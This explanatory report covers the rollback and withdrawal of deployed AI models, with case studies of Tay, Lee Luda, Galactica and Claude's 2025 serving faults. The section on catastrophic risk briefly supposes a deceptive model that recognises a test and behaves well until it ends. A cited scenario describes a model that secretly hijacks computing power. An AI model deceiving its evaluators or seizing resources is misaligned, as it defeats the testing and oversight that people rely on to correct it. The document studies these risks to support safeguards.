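# Rollbacks and withdrawals of deployed AI models and their rising cost

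## What it means to take back a deployed AI model

A deployed AI model is one that people already use, either through a chatbot or through a product that runs the model in the background. Developers, customers and governments sometimes take such a model back. An update may have made a chatbot worse, a regulator may have ordered a service offline, or a customer may no longer trust its supplier.

A rollback replaces a new version of a model, or of its settings, with the previous version. A withdrawal ends access to a model because of a fault, a danger or an order. A restriction keeps the model in service but limits who may use it, how much, or for what. Developers usually remove old models through a planned process instead. They first announce a removal date, which is called deprecation, and on that date they remove the model in favour of a newer one, which is called retirement.

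Some researchers expect each generation of AI to be harder to take back than the last, because more people and systems will depend on it. Others expect replacement to get easier as rival models multiply. The disagreement matters for safety because releasing AI step by step protects the public only if the developer can undo a step.

### How a model reaches its users, and who can switch it off

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable machines. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the developer owns or rents. Members of the public mostly use hosted models through an app, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Businesses write software that sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. They can also buy access to the same model through a cloud company.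 *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which sets out a method for replacing models in commercial products, names Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as typical hosts and explains that the models are often proprietary or too large for customers to run themselves.

On all three routes, the request goes to a machine controlled by somebody else, who can stop answering. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of how open-source projects replace discontinued models, contrasts this with ordinary software. A programmer can keep an old code library for years after its maker loses interest, but once a provider shuts a model down, every request to it fails.

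A developer that hosts its model can also take milder steps than withdrawing it. Besides discontinuing the model, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring use, capping the rate of requests, revoking a customer's access and updating safeguards. When a cloud company resells a model, it may share the developer's power to remove the model altogether, depending on contracts and technical permissions, according to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Only the developer can disable selected features. A business partner with its own copy of the weights could also keep running a model after the developer had withdrawn it, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers to require compliance in their contracts with such partners.

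Hosts' written procedures for withdrawing models are patchy. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that apply while models run, found four vendors with documented steps to slow, suspend and end access, each only in part. Google's cloud service has specific consent and revocation terms for some of Anthropic's models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

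Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delist the model, which stops many casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a repaired version but can only hope that people adopt it, whereas the host of a closed model can repair it for everyone at once. According to the MAIAM paper, other people can also retrain an open model, remove its safety mechanisms, build it into an autonomous agent and redistribute it, all without the developer's knowledge.

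The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through an API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. For twelve days, Moonshot could have ended public use of the model by turning off its own service. It permanently lost that power when it published the weights. Once a model's weights are public, its developer also can't effectively limit who uses it. In July, Moonshot had closed Kimi K3, an earlier model, to new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the planned release of K3's weights would let other organisations host and modify the model themselves.

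A little control over an open model remains after its release, because large-scale use needs large data centres. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could trace a harmful copy on their machines and shut it down, much as web hosts take down sites that sell illegal drugs. This would not work for a copy on private hardware.

How much this limits the value of withdrawing a closed model depends on how far open models lag behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a public closed model first matched the scores that the leading open models had on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026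 analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The larger figure may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

The lag between closed and open models can also be much smaller in the areas that worry people. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's August 2025 test of its open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. A developer that withdraws a closed model because of what it can do therefore probably delays the spread of those abilities by some months, since an open model with similar abilities is likely to follow and nobody will be able to withdraw it.

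### Five kinds of correction

Short of switching a model off, a host has many ways to respond to trouble. O'Brien and colleagues sort them into five kinds:

1. Limits on users. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or cuts off everyone except an approved list.
2. Limits on frequency. The developer caps the number of prompts, the number of calls the model makes to other software, the number of users, or the number of applications built on the model.
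3. Limits on capabilities. The developer filters dangerous outputs, shortens the text the model can handle at once, stops customers from retraining it, or trains it away from a dangerous skill.
4. Limits on uses. The developer bans high-stakes applications, offers narrower versions of the model for single purposes, or stops it from browsing the web and operating other tools.
5. Shutdown. The developer pulls the model from the market, cuts power to the machines that run it, destroys it, or bars its return until an independent reviewer approves.

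Every measure on the list except shutdown is a restriction, and developers can combine the measures. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send each hour. The higher cap makes autonomous agents practical, and political operatives use them to destabilise a small country's government. The company stalls the agents by restoring the old cap, but exempts customers it has already approved, such as emergency services and energy firms.

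This scheme does not list rollback separately, but includes it as a temporary measure in which the developer offers customers an older model while repairing the new one. Banning a use is harder than it sounds, because the developer has to know who its customers are and what they do with the model.

### Three levels of reversal

The five kinds describe what the developer does. The effect on users depends more on what they have left afterwards, and by that measure reversals fall into three levels of increasing difficulty.

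The easiest way to take back a deployed model is to undo an update, because the earlier version still exists and customers' software worked with it a few days or weeks before. Developers can make this easier with a canary release, which gives the new version to a small share of users first. The main danger is that the earlier version may have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues allow for this by letting a removal from the market cover previous versions too.

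Removing a model is harder while others remain. Users then need a fallback to replace it, which may be an older model, a competitor's model or manual work. The switching cost is the money, time and quality lost in moving to the fallback. The new model may respond differently to the same instructions, and Kim found that some replacements rejected settings the old model had accepted, so changing the model's name in the code did not restore service. People attached to a chatbot's manner may find no substitute acceptable. Dependence, the degree to which people or systems do worse when a model is removed, can be emotional as well as practical.

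The hardest option is to do without such models altogether. Conventional software or human staff must then take over, which works only if somebody has kept the software running and the staff in practice. This could become necessary because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a dangerous ability found in one model may exist in most models above a certain size or of a certain design. Switching to a competitor would then leave the danger in place. In another of their scenarios, a model secretly hijacks computing power, and its developer shuts it down and refuses to bring back any earlier model until tests show that the earlier ones would not do the same.

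### The claim that reversal gets costlier

O'Brien and colleagues write in a footnote that the "dependency problem will worsen over time". They argue that more users will adopt the models, so a removal will hurt more people. They also expect users to adopt them for more sensitive work, so each interruption will do more damage, which in some industries could include loss of life.

Customers, shareholders and possibly regulators would resist a removal. The company would lose revenue and reputation, less cautious rivals would pick up its customers, and it might face claims under contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies "may become less willing to pull their models" once many other products depend on them. Their examples of quick removals are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which lasted 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, which lasted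 three days. As they note, neither was available long enough for others to come to depend on it. The two cases therefore show only that removal is easy when almost nobody relies on a model, and the pressures described above were still a forecast in 2023.

It was also a new form of what people now call the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can control it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", a line from the book that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, and called a technology entrenched when that cost had grown high.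 The warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He advised keeping several options open and preferring decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply.

Frontier AI shows only some of those signs. Data centres are large, expensive and specialised, but an operator can quickly switch the same chips to a different model, so the investment ties a company to AI much more than to any one model. Collingridge was also writing about whole technologies, while a withdrawal usually concerns a single product.

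That difference affects what the rising-cost claim predicts. If users depend on a particular model, its manner or its quirks, their dependence grows while that model is in service and largely starts afresh when a successor arrives. If they depend on having some capable model, their dependence keeps growing across generations, but removing any single model could still cause little disruption as long as a good substitute exists. The claim could therefore be true of giving up AI altogether without being true of reversing an update.

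### The case for cheaper replacement

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, accepts that the tension between knowledge and control is real, but argues that experience refutes the most pessimistic view, that control always comes too late. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road but later cleaned them up. Civil aviation and nuclear power became safe even though their worst failures are rare and hard to predict. Engineers built in several layers of protection, and a limited number of competent organisations ran the equipment.

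Only a few companies run the strongest hosted AI models, which makes those models similar to nuclear plants, whereas many people can run an open model. According to the article, late control succeeds only where the damage stays reversible in the meantime. The article also lists diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest risks to manage, and general-purpose AI fits that description fairly well.

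A more direct objection is that models are becoming interchangeable. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists what keeps customers from switching, including accumulated chat history and coding tools built into a company's development process. It calls these barriers "not insurmountable" when the price difference is large enough. A startup called Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. But Lindy switched to save money, presumably at a time that suited it, while a company whose model disappears overnight cannot choose whether or when to switch.

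Practice and better tools should help as well. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* reports that businesses already have to replace their hosted models about once a year, and that testing each replacement by hand costs too much. It proposes a method meant to make choosing a new model and rewriting prompts more systematic. In Kim's data from public code on GitHub, the median replacement added 14 lines, which suggests that the programming is often trivial. The median was 693 lines for applications that had retrained a model on their own data, because the retrained version became unavailable when the model it was based on was withdrawn.

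The same study also contains evidence for the pessimists' view. An estimated 82 per cent of replacements came after the shutdown date, although the providers had announced it weeks or months ahead, and only 8 per cent of projects that named their new model had changed provider. Easy replacement does little good in an emergency if people have not prepared for it. Lines of code also do not measure any loss of quality.

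### Why reversal matters for catastrophic risk

Testing before release will miss some dangers. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons: the tests are immature, users combine models with tools that nobody tested, and a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Reversing a deployment is the fallback when testing misses a danger. Closing the account of someone who has used a model to design a pathogen achieves little if that person has already circulated the design, but reversal can still stop the next person if it comes soon enough.

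*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the timing problem as the inequality τ_capability < τ_response, meaning that important changes to deployed systems arrive faster than anyone can assess them and respond. Safeguards can still work under these conditions, since existing limits may cover the change or the developer may delay it. But any delay that dependence on a model adds to the decision to withdraw it increases τ_response.

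*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) turns the point into a design rule that few businesses building on AI today would want enforced on them. A deployment must not create dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown. If it has, the operator must restore the ability to shut the system down before letting it continue any safety-related work.

### Six questions for each case

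Whether reversal really is getting harder is a matter of evidence, and the cases differ so much that they need common measures.

- Who decided: the developer, a customer, a cloud company, a court or a government?
- How long did the decision take, counted from the first clear sign of trouble?
- How long did it take to carry out? A developer can replace a setting within hours, while a large organisation may need months to remove a model from its systems.
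- What did users fall back on, and how much worse was it?
- Who bore the cost? A developer that loses revenue has a reason to hesitate. One that can pass the cost to its customers has less.
- Did the reversal hold, or did the model or feature come back, and if it came back, had anyone fixed the fault?

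## Early withdrawals: Tay, Lee Luda and Galactica, 2016 to 2022

The best-known early withdrawals came between a few hours and a few weeks after launch, and none of them stopped a customer's business. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, the South Korean startup Scatter Lab withdrew its chatbot Lee Luda in 2021, and Meta closed the public demo of its science model Galactica in 2022.

### Tay, March 2016

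Microsoft's research arm and Bing team released Tay on 23 March 2016 (Vanian 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Tay was a Twitter account that imitated a 19-year-old woman, and anyone on the site could talk to it. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* explains that Tay used people's replies to refine its later conversations. Strangers could therefore change the bot's behaviour while it ran, without access to Microsoft's systems.

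eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that within hours Tay was repeating racially and politically charged remarks and then producing its own. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users. The company took Tay offline after about 16 hours, and that Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised for tweets that "do not represent who we are or what we stand for".

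A rollback would probably not have helped. Microsoft could have reset Tay to its Wednesday morning state, but the same users could have taught it the same things again.

Microsoft alone decided to withdraw Tay, and the evidence for doing so was public. Tay was free, no other product ran on it, and its users could talk to one another instead. Microsoft's experiment ended, and the company's reputation suffered somewhat.

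### Lee Luda, December 2020 to January 2021

Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020. It attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month, according to *South Korea*, an account of the case by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. In early January users complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. Kim (2021) reported in *The Korea Times* that it also gave out people's names, addresses and bank account numbers. Scatter Lab withdrew it that month, about three weeks after the launch.

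The leak came from how Scatter Lab built the chatbot. The company also ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that collected users' conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service. People submitted excerpts to Science of Love for dating advice. Scatter Lab trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion of these messages, from around 600,000 people, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. It then put 100 million messages written by women in their twenties into a database. Luda replied by picking one of them, so a stranger could receive a sentence that a woman had sent in private.

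South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, opened an investigation on 12 January. Organised groups sought punishment rather than the chatbot's return. On 13 January, civic groups called for a strict penalty and binding legal rules on AI, Asia Economy reported.

On 28 April 2021 the commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) divides this into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and an administrative fine of 47.8 million. The penalty was the commission's first against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information. Scatter Lab had relied on a clause about "new service development" in its apps' terms, but the commission ruled that users could not have guessed from those words that their messages would be used for a chatbot.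 Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports that the eight violations also included collecting children's data without a guardian's consent and keeping the data of people who had closed their accounts. The commission's chairman said that even experts had disagreed about the case.

The penalty came to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose messages Scatter Lab had used. In a later civil case, the Seoul Eastern District Court awarded plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each on 12 June 2025, as Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports. The court rejected the company's arguments that it had disguised people's identities well enough and that training the model counted as scientific research. Scatter Lab appealed, according to MLex's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*.

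Scatter Lab incurred these costs because the regulator and the court punished what it had done with the messages, not because it withdrew Luda. Leaving the chatbot online would probably have cost the company more. Scatter Lab later relaunched Luda.

### Galactica, November 2022

Meta built Galactica to help researchers cope with the volume of scientific literature. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe in *Galactica* how they trained it on 106 billion tokens, or fragments of text, mostly from 48 million papers. They hoped that language models would replace search engines as the usual way to access scientific knowledge. They reported that Galactica scored 68.2 per cent on a test of recalling equations, against 49.0 per cent for the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

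Scientists who tried the public demo soon found that it invented papers and attributed them to real authors. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* quotes a thread by Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, who wrote that the demo's answers were "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of automatic filters.

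Ross Taylor, who led the project, told the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the model invented some of the citations because the team had raised its temperature for the demo (Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*). Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, and raising it improved the prose but made the citations worse. Meta could have lowered it again without taking the demo down, but that would have fixed only part of the problem. On Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* page, Meta warns that the model is often prone to making things up and that training on academic text does not prevent this.

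Meta closed the demo early on Thursday 17 November, two or three days after opening it. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, said a year later that the company did so to avoid misleading people, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*. Meta may have had other reasons. Taylor told Lambert that people would be astonished by the true reasons, but was not sure he could discuss them.

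No product depended on the demo, but one might have soon. Taylor's team had agreed with Overleaf, an online editor that many scientists use to write papers, to build Galactica into the editor as a writing assistant that would supply citations on request. If Meta had closed the service after that, it would have interrupted people's work.

### The weights stayed online

Meta withdrew the Galactica demo website but left the model in circulation. In its statement, Meta called the closure a pause and told researchers that the models were still available. On 18 November an employee of Hugging Face, the site that hosted the weights, turned off the feature that let visitors try the largest version on its page, according to the change log of Hugging Face's *galactica-120b* (2022). In mid-2026 anyone could still download the weights under a non-commercial licence, and Hugging Face counted 701 downloads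 of the largest version in a month.

Other researchers published models built on Galactica more than a year after its demo closed. In *GeoGalactica*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained the 30-billion-parameter version further on 65 billion tokens of geoscience text, then tuned it on a million examples of questions and instructions with answers. *Small Molecule Optimization with Large Language Models* (2024) used two of the smaller versions as the basis for Chemlactica, a pair of chemistry models trained on data about 110 million molecules.

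Galactica is weak evidence that withdrawing a model is easy, because the people most likely to depend on it were specialists who could run it themselves and so kept access to it. If the weights had been dangerous, closing the demo would have done very little to reduce the risk.

### Those who thought the withdrawal a loss

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was the most prominent person to resent the closure. "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it," he tweeted, and then asked the critics whether they were happy. He also argued that the misuse of language models people had long warned about had mostly not happened. This was a poor answer to Black, whose main complaint was that the model would deceive people who used it honestly.

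Lambert and Taylor both thought the backlash was overblown, though Taylor accepted some of the blame. In a statement that Willison (2023) republished, Taylor said that an overstretched team of eight had released a base model "without checks". A base model has not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The demo carried four warnings about invented content. The team had wanted to learn what scientists would ask, so that it could train later models on similar questions. Closing the demo stopped the team from collecting those questions, which was probably Meta's main practical loss.

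Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, took a position between the two camps in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. Ng admired the research and disliked the abuse its authors received, but wished the model had been assessed more thoroughly before release, perhaps through trials with limited access. Ng praised how quickly it was withdrawn. Ng also suggested that a more trusted company would have had more leeway, citing Stability AI, which released its image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and met little criticism.

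The defenders soon gained some support from the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November, less than two weeks after Meta closed the demo. ChatGPT also made things up, yet it stayed online and reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, so invented content was evidently not enough to force a withdrawal. Taylor credits ChatGPT's success partly to its chat format. Taylor thinks Galactica might also have succeeded with better luck, but that a better model would not have helped because people still associated Meta with controversies such as the 2016 election.

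The episode also affected how Meta released its next model, Llama, in February 2023. Researchers had to fill in a form to get access. LeCun explained that people had thrown "vitriol" at Meta the last time it made a language model available to everyone. The restriction failed within about a week, when somebody posted a download link to the weights on the message board 4chan.

### Why these withdrawals were cheap

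O'Brien and colleagues' explanation for Tay and Galactica, that nobody had time to depend on them, seems to fit Luda too. None of the three had paying customers whose work would stop, and no other companies had built them into products. Microsoft and Meta had also presented their systems as research, so closing them broke no commercial promise.

Labeling Galactica as research made it easier for Meta to withdraw the model but did not keep users' expectations low, despite what Meta later suggested. Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica was "absolutely a research project" and that people had wrongly expected to write their papers with it. But LeCun had tweeted on launch day that Galactica "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", as quoted in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022), a post on the statistician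 Andrew Gelman's blog. The Overleaf agreement also suggested that Galactica was meant for writing papers.

A large audience did not make withdrawal difficult either. Luda had about 750,000 users, and Scatter Lab could still switch it off within weeks. How much those users would have lost depends on how attached they had become, and people could already become attached to chatbots at the time. Microsoft had launched a similar bot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a *New York Times* report that millions of young Chinese people exchanged messages with it, often turning to it after a broken heart or a lost job, and that many told it "I love you". Closing XiaoIce in 2016 would have been a much greater loss to users than closing Tay, although Microsoft ran both and their technology was of the same generation.

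### The selection problem

XiaoIce is missing from lists of early withdrawals because Microsoft did not have to withdraw it. The systems on those lists all failed quickly and were withdrawn early, which limited the disruption. They show how disruptive it is to remove a system in its first hours or weeks, but not how disruptive it would have been to remove a popular one after two years.

Tay, Lee Luda and Galactica also failed in public. Anyone could read Tay's tweets, and a scientist could recognise within minutes that Galactica had invented a paper. Other harms take longer to appear. O'Brien and colleagues cite new methods of misuse that people develop after a release, and job losses that leave critical industries more vulnerable. By the time such a harm is clear, customers may have been building on the model for years.

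From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab kept AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub together with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages, which revealed 22 first names and 34 locations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. This exposure lasted about fifteen months and ended only in the month when Luda's insults caused a scandal, within weeks of the chatbot's release.

Comparing Tay with an AI model for businesses withdrawn in 2026 would exaggerate any rise in the cost of withdrawal, because the two differ in purpose and time in service as well as in generation. A fairer comparison would match systems that did similar work and had been in service for similar periods. It would also count faulty systems that companies kept running, such as ChatGPT in 2022, which made up information, and Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023, because a company that finds withdrawal too expensive may never attempt it.

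## How software releases are undone, and what changes when the release is a model

Microsoft, Scatter Lab and Meta each ended a whole service. An established service cannot shut down every time an update goes wrong, so software companies have learned to undo updates instead. Updates often trigger outages. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which sorts thousands of the company's outages from 2010 to 2017 by trigger, attributes 37 per cent to new program code, 31 per cent to new configuration (settings) and 2 per cent to hardware.

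Google's engineers assume that any release may contain a bug, so they plan how to undo it before they start. In *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, Hilton (2017) describes the company's philosophy as "Rollbacks are normal". A team that suspects a fault in a new release restores the old version first and looks for the cause afterwards. Hilton warns against releasing a quick repair instead. Hurried repairs at Google have often failed or made things worse, because people make mistakes under pressure and the repaired version has not gone through the usual tests. Hilton also advises teams that have not rolled anything back for a few weeks to practise a rollback while nothing is wrong.

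### How engineers keep a way back open

A rollback requires an exact copy of the old version. A build turns the source code that programmers write into a program that machines can run. Google's *Release Engineering* sets the standard that two people who build the same revision on different machines should get identical results. Each build therefore uses fixed versions of its tools and libraries instead of those installed on the machine. The release system gives every package a unique identifier. It can package the settings separately from the program, so that engineers can restore last week's settings without changing the program.

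The new version first goes to a small share of traffic, which is called a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a version that fails on 20 per cent of requests. Sending it only 5 per cent of the traffic limits these failures to 1 per cent of all requests. So few failures can be lost among ordinary errors, so engineers have to measure the canary separately and compare it with the rest of the service over the same period. Comparing it with an earlier period is risky because people use a service differently at weekends. Google also advises running one canary at a time and judging it on no more than about a dozen measurements.

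Software can do much of this monitoring. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared Google system that automatically analyses key measurements during a change. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* explains that a typical update starts on a few machines, spreads to one data centre and then goes everywhere, with a period of observation at each stage. Google's tools reverse the update if it fails at any stage. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends triggering automatic rollbacks when faults, delays, memory use or logged errors pass set limits, even before anyone knows whether the new release caused the problem. This makes sense only where an unnecessary rollback does little harm.

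Reinstalling the old version on every server can take too long. One solution is blue/green deployment, in which engineers run two complete production environments, one with the old version and one with the new, and switch users between them. AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* recommends keeping the old environment running for a set period after the switch, so that a single action can return all users to the old version. However, running two environments takes twice the resources.

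Engineers can also avoid a full rollback by building a switch, or feature flag, into the program for each new feature. With Google's flag systems, engineers typically turn a feature on for 1 to 10 per cent of users first, and they can reverse each change independently. Flags are especially useful for phone apps, because the company can turn a feature off from its own servers instead of waiting for people to install an update.

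A company also needs a rule for when to stop releases. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a game service that aims to answer 99.9 per cent of requests correctly. The remaining 0.1 per cent is its error budget, or 1,000 failures if the service receives a million requests in four weeks. Once failures exceed the budget, the team halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. Because everyone has agreed to the rule in advance, engineers do not have to persuade the product's managers to stop releases during an outage.

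### How rare a fault a canary can catch

If a fault appears at random in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of it appearing at least once in *n* trial conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In 10,000 trial conversations, a fault that affects 1 in 2,000 should appear about five times, and has a 99.3 per cent chance of appearing at least once. A fault that affects 1 in 100,000 has only a 9.5 per cent chance of appearing at all.

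A developer would need to test about 300,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in every 100,000. After full release, a chatbot with ten million conversations a day would produce that fault about a hundred times daily. This would matter little if the fault were a clumsy sentence, but it would be serious if the fault were usable advice on making a weapon.

The formula also assumes that somebody recognises the fault on sight, but a slightly worse answer is much harder to recognise than a crash. Suppose users complain about 2 per cent of conversations even when nothing is wrong. In 10,000 conversations that makes about 200 complaints, and chance typically moves the total up or down by about 14. Five extra complaints from the 1-in-2,000 fault would go unnoticed unless they had something distinctive in common. A canary can also miss a common fault if it leaves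 out the people affected, such as speakers of one language.

### Data that the old version cannot read

A rollback can fail even when both versions of a program work correctly. Engineers at Amazon found that the most common reason is a change in the format programs use to store or exchange data, according to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*. If a new version starts compressing the files it saves, for example, the old version cannot read them, and rolling back causes an outage.

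Amazon solves this by splitting the change into two releases. The first lets every server read the new format while still writing the old one. The second, usually a few days later, starts writing the new format. Engineers can undo the second release safely because the servers can still read both formats. But they can no longer undo both releases, because the software that ran before the first one cannot read the new files.

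Databases need similar care. In *Blue Green Deployment*, Fowler recommends first changing the database to support both the old and new versions of the program, checking that everything works, and only then releasing the new version.

Ordinary software can become harder to roll back the longer a new version runs, unless engineers do extra work beforehand. Amazon calls choices that are hard to reverse "one-way doors" and tries to avoid them.

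### What is different about a model

The weights are one of several layers behind a chatbot's answer. The system prompt gives the model standing instructions. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. The serving code sends each request to a machine, runs the calculations and selects the words of the answer. A developer can change or roll back each layer without touching the others. Replacing a system prompt only involves swapping a few lines of text, but to replace the weights, the developer has to load a very large file onto many machines.

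A model can therefore get worse while its weights stay the same. In April 2024 some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that Willison republished, that tens of thousands of identical servers all loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. That was a good answer then, but it would not have covered the faults of 2025, which were in the serving code at a time when Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of hardware.

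Ordinary software usually has a specification, so a test can check, for example, whether a program returned the right price. Nobody can write down everything a chatbot should reply, so developers rely on evaluations, which are sets of scored tasks. These can miss problems that the tasks do not cover.

Even comparing old and new answers directly is difficult, because the same model can answer the same request differently. tianpan.co's *Temperature zero is not determinism* (2026) describes a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines sent one request to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, despite using temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Standard serving code can round numbers differently depending on how many requests a machine processes together, and a tiny difference can change a word. Code that avoids this made all 1,000 answers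 identical, but in a speed test it took 55 seconds, compared with 26 for ordinary code. An improved version took 42 seconds, but most developers would probably still choose the faster ordinary code.

Feature flags are also less useful for a model's behaviour. Engineers can usually switch off a faulty payment button because its code is separate from the rest. Training adjusts weights that the model uses for many kinds of answer, so engineers have no flag that switches off only a behaviour such as the flattery that led OpenAI to roll back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

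Keeping the old version ready to run is also expensive. Storing old weights is cheap, but running them takes chips, which are scarce. In April 2026, when its annualised revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that more computing capacity would come online in the following months. A full second environment would be hard to justify to customers waiting for that capacity. A developer can save chips by replacing the old version gradually, machine by machine, and rolling back stays easy while some machines still run it. Rolling back becomes harder if the new version needs fewer chips per user and the developer has used the saving to admit more users, because the old version could then no longer serve everyone.

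Stored data causes a different problem for AI models from the one Amazon describes. Some chatbots save notes about their users, and in a long conversation the model rereads its earlier answers. An older model can usually read this material, since most of it is plain text. But if a faulty version saved a false note about a user, the older version will still use it after the rollback. Deleting everything written since the update would also remove useful notes. Amazon's engineers label stored data with the version of the code that wrote it. AI developers could label notes with the model version in the same way, so that they at least know which ones to check.

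### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude reported worse answers. Anthropic eventually traced the decline to three overlapping faults, all in the way it served the model. The dates below come from learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed copy of Anthropic's own account.

| Fault | Start | Models | How Anthropic corrected it |
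|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Repaired the routing on 4 September; finished deploying the repair by 18 September |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back the change on 2 September |
| The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September; also rolled back Sonnet 4 |

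For more than three weeks, the first fault affected only about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, which Anthropic's routing code mistakenly sent to servers being prepared to handle a million tokens of text at once. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. A person whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to return there with the next one, so some people were affected much more than the average suggests. About 30 per cent of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were much less affected. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI.

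The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious errors.

The third fault was in how the serving code chose each token. The code calculates a probability for every candidate and selects from the most likely ones, which Anthropic found with a fast approximate method. In December 2024 its engineers added a workaround because the most likely token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero. They later concluded that the cause was a mismatch in numerical precision between two parts of the calculation, and on 26 August 2025 they released a fix and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which made the approximate method return completely wrong results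 for some combinations of model and workload.

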